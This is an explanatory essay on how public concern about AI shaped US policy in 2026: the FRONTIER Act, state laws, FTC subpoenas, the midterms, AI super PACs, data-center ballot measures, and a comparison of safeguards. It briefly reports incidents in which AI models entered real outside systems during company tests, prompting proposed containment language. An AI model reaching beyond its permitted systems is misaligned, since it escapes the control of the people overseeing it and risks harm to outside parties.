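Gilens and Page (2014) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes. Once they accounted for the views of the rich and of interest groups, average citizens' views had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on most of these questions, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion counted. They also found that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. By that rough standard, the 86% support Quinnipiac found for independent safety standards makes a law possible but not likely. The American system favors the status quo, which hinders new limits on AI but also protects existing ones.

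### What governments did in 2026

On June 2 the Trump administration issued an executive order that modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models but otherwise kept its hands-off approach, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. Two days later, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House plan that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

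The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23, with sponsors from both parties. It would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks, with stricter rules for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted a Democratic congressman in August to ask for new language in the bill on containing AI models. He wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). The incident influenced at least one legislator's proposal, though it hardly moved the national polls.

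The bill did not move that quickly. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that legislators had become more willing to regulate AI but might take a while to do it. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September, the only measure that could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

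States had acted earlier. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws came before the alarm of 2026, and few voters can have chosen their legislators because of AI, so a few committed politicians probably did more to get them passed than widespread public concern did. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after many technology companies opposed it.

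The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices to investigate AI companies without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models. The FTC's power is better suited to a company that misleads its customers about safety than to one that honestly describes a dangerous system or never sells it.

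### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centers helped them win some important races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centers central to his campaign and calling his opponent "the face of data centers". *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that in Texas, the Democrat who won the Senate race wanted to end a tax break for data centers, and the new governor had called for a temporary halt to building them. But *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so it is unclear how many people voted differently because of AI.

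The AI industry also spent heavily through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

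In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost, and so did most of those backed by Public First. This suggests that voters were rejecting Republicans more than a position on AI. The results would have been good evidence of a backlash against the industry if Leading the Future's candidates had done badly and Public First's had not.

An even larger total, $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI combined, has similar problems. The two industries' super PACs together were on the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the spending, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), so the total reflects crypto spending more than AI spending.

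The most expensive election fight over AI came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York City. The industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First, which wants stronger rules, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the industry didn't get an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

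Public concern did seem to affect the lobbyists. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Money may still work after an election, when fewer people are watching and legislators argue over the exact wording of a bill.

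### Voters hit data centers

On the same day as the midterms, 41 local measures on data centers appeared on ballots in ten states, and voters favored restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of them. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. This is the clearest case of concern about AI turning into rules. (Some of the votes, in Illinois for example, were only advisory.)

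Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so 40 out of 41 overstates how hostile the average town is. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building data centers.

The voters' reasons had little to do with dangerous uses of AI. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) emphasizes electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility bills and pollution. These are good reasons to vote against a data center, but an AI company can build it in another town, and existing data centers can run a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one. If enough places refused,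 a shortage of computing power could slow all AI development, including safety research and useful products.

Johannes Caspar, the former Hamburg regulator, thought Germans had turned against Google's Street View cars partly because the cars were visible. Data centers may likewise stir opposition to AI, because they are large and noisy and people can protest outside them. A bank's decision to let software reject loan applications has no physical site to picket.

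The public can't see some of the riskiest uses of AI. Companies run new models internally before releasing them, and may let them write code, do research or test computer security. Customers and passersby don't encounter the models at this stage, so they can't cancel or complain. In the incidents of summer 2026, models entered real outside systems during companies' own tests, and most people learned of it only because the companies disclosed it. If a company keeps such an event secret and nobody outside notices, public concern can't influence how the company responds.

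### Whether concern arrives in time

Some rules for earlier technologies arrived before launch, while the slowest, Australia's minimum age for social media, came 19 years after the first protests. A late rule can still help if the harm is reversible, since a company can delete recordings or blur a house in its images. But it can't reverse deaths from an AI disaster, or retrieve a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

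Opponents of nuclear power could act early because a reactor needed permits before it could run. Congress has created no such permit for training a powerful AI model or using it inside a company, so a worried county has no hearing at which to object. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Smith thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

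Public concern can help prevent a large accident if a smaller one comes first. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its driverless permits in California three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state could act quickly because the accident happened on a public street and regulators already had the power to intervene. Relying on the same sequence with AI means hoping that the first serious failure will be visible and survivable.

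### Safeguards that don't need lasting alarm

Public concern may be most useful for creating safeguards that keep working after it fades. The table compares four of them.

| Safeguard | Can it act before anyone gets hurt? | Does it cover models that only a company's own staff use? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | Yes | Only if they apply before release |
| Standing regulator | Yes | Only if it has the right to inspect |
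| Incident reporting | Yes, if there are near misses | Only if companies must report internal incidents |
| Liability | Only by deterring companies | Only if someone outside suffers harm and can prove the cause |

A *limit fixed in advance* is a rule about what must happen if a system crosses some line. For example, a law could forbid companies to release any model that gives useful help with making biological weapons. Such a limit doesn't depend on public alarm at the time it applies, and people tend to get used to rules once they are in force, as they did with smoking bans. The main objection is that legislators have to choose the line before they understand the danger. A badly chosen line could block useful products or miss the real threat, and it could outlast the reasons for it, as Germany's nuclear phase-out outlasted much of the fear behind it. Companies can more easily update limits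 they set for themselves, but they can also loosen them under pressure from competitors.

A *standing regulator* has staff whose job is to keep watching after the public loses interest. It can respond to new evidence without a new law, as the FTC did in 2026. But professionals can also come to treat danger as normal, as NASA did with the space shuttle's faulty seals. A regulator may grow too close to the companies it oversees, or answer to a government that wants it to ignore problems. It may also lack the technical means to check what a product transmits, as Hamburg's regulator found when encryption hid most of the data Meta's camera glasses were sending.

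*Incident reporting* helps people judge the risk of rare disasters, since a few years without one are weak evidence of safety. In the example above, five years without a disaster lowered belief in the dangerous figure only to 48%, but five years without a near miss lowered it to 26%. One near miss in a single year would raise it from 50% to about 95% (0.20 ÷ 0.21). These figures assume that near misses come from the same faults as disasters, and that companies notice and report them. A company that expects a fine or bad publicity has a reason not to look hard for them. To address this problem, American aviation has since 1976 let pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in return for some protection from penalties. Reports are also useless if nobody has to act on them, and frequent minor reports could make serious warnings seem routine.

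*Liability* makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful whether or not the public is worried. It works best for frequent, moderate harms with identifiable victims, and badly for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is $1 billion, so liability gives it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Governments can narrow this gap by making companies buy insurance. American nuclear operators must buy it and also share the cost of a large accident at any operator's reactor, but the same law caps what they owe, which leaves the public exposed to the largest losses.
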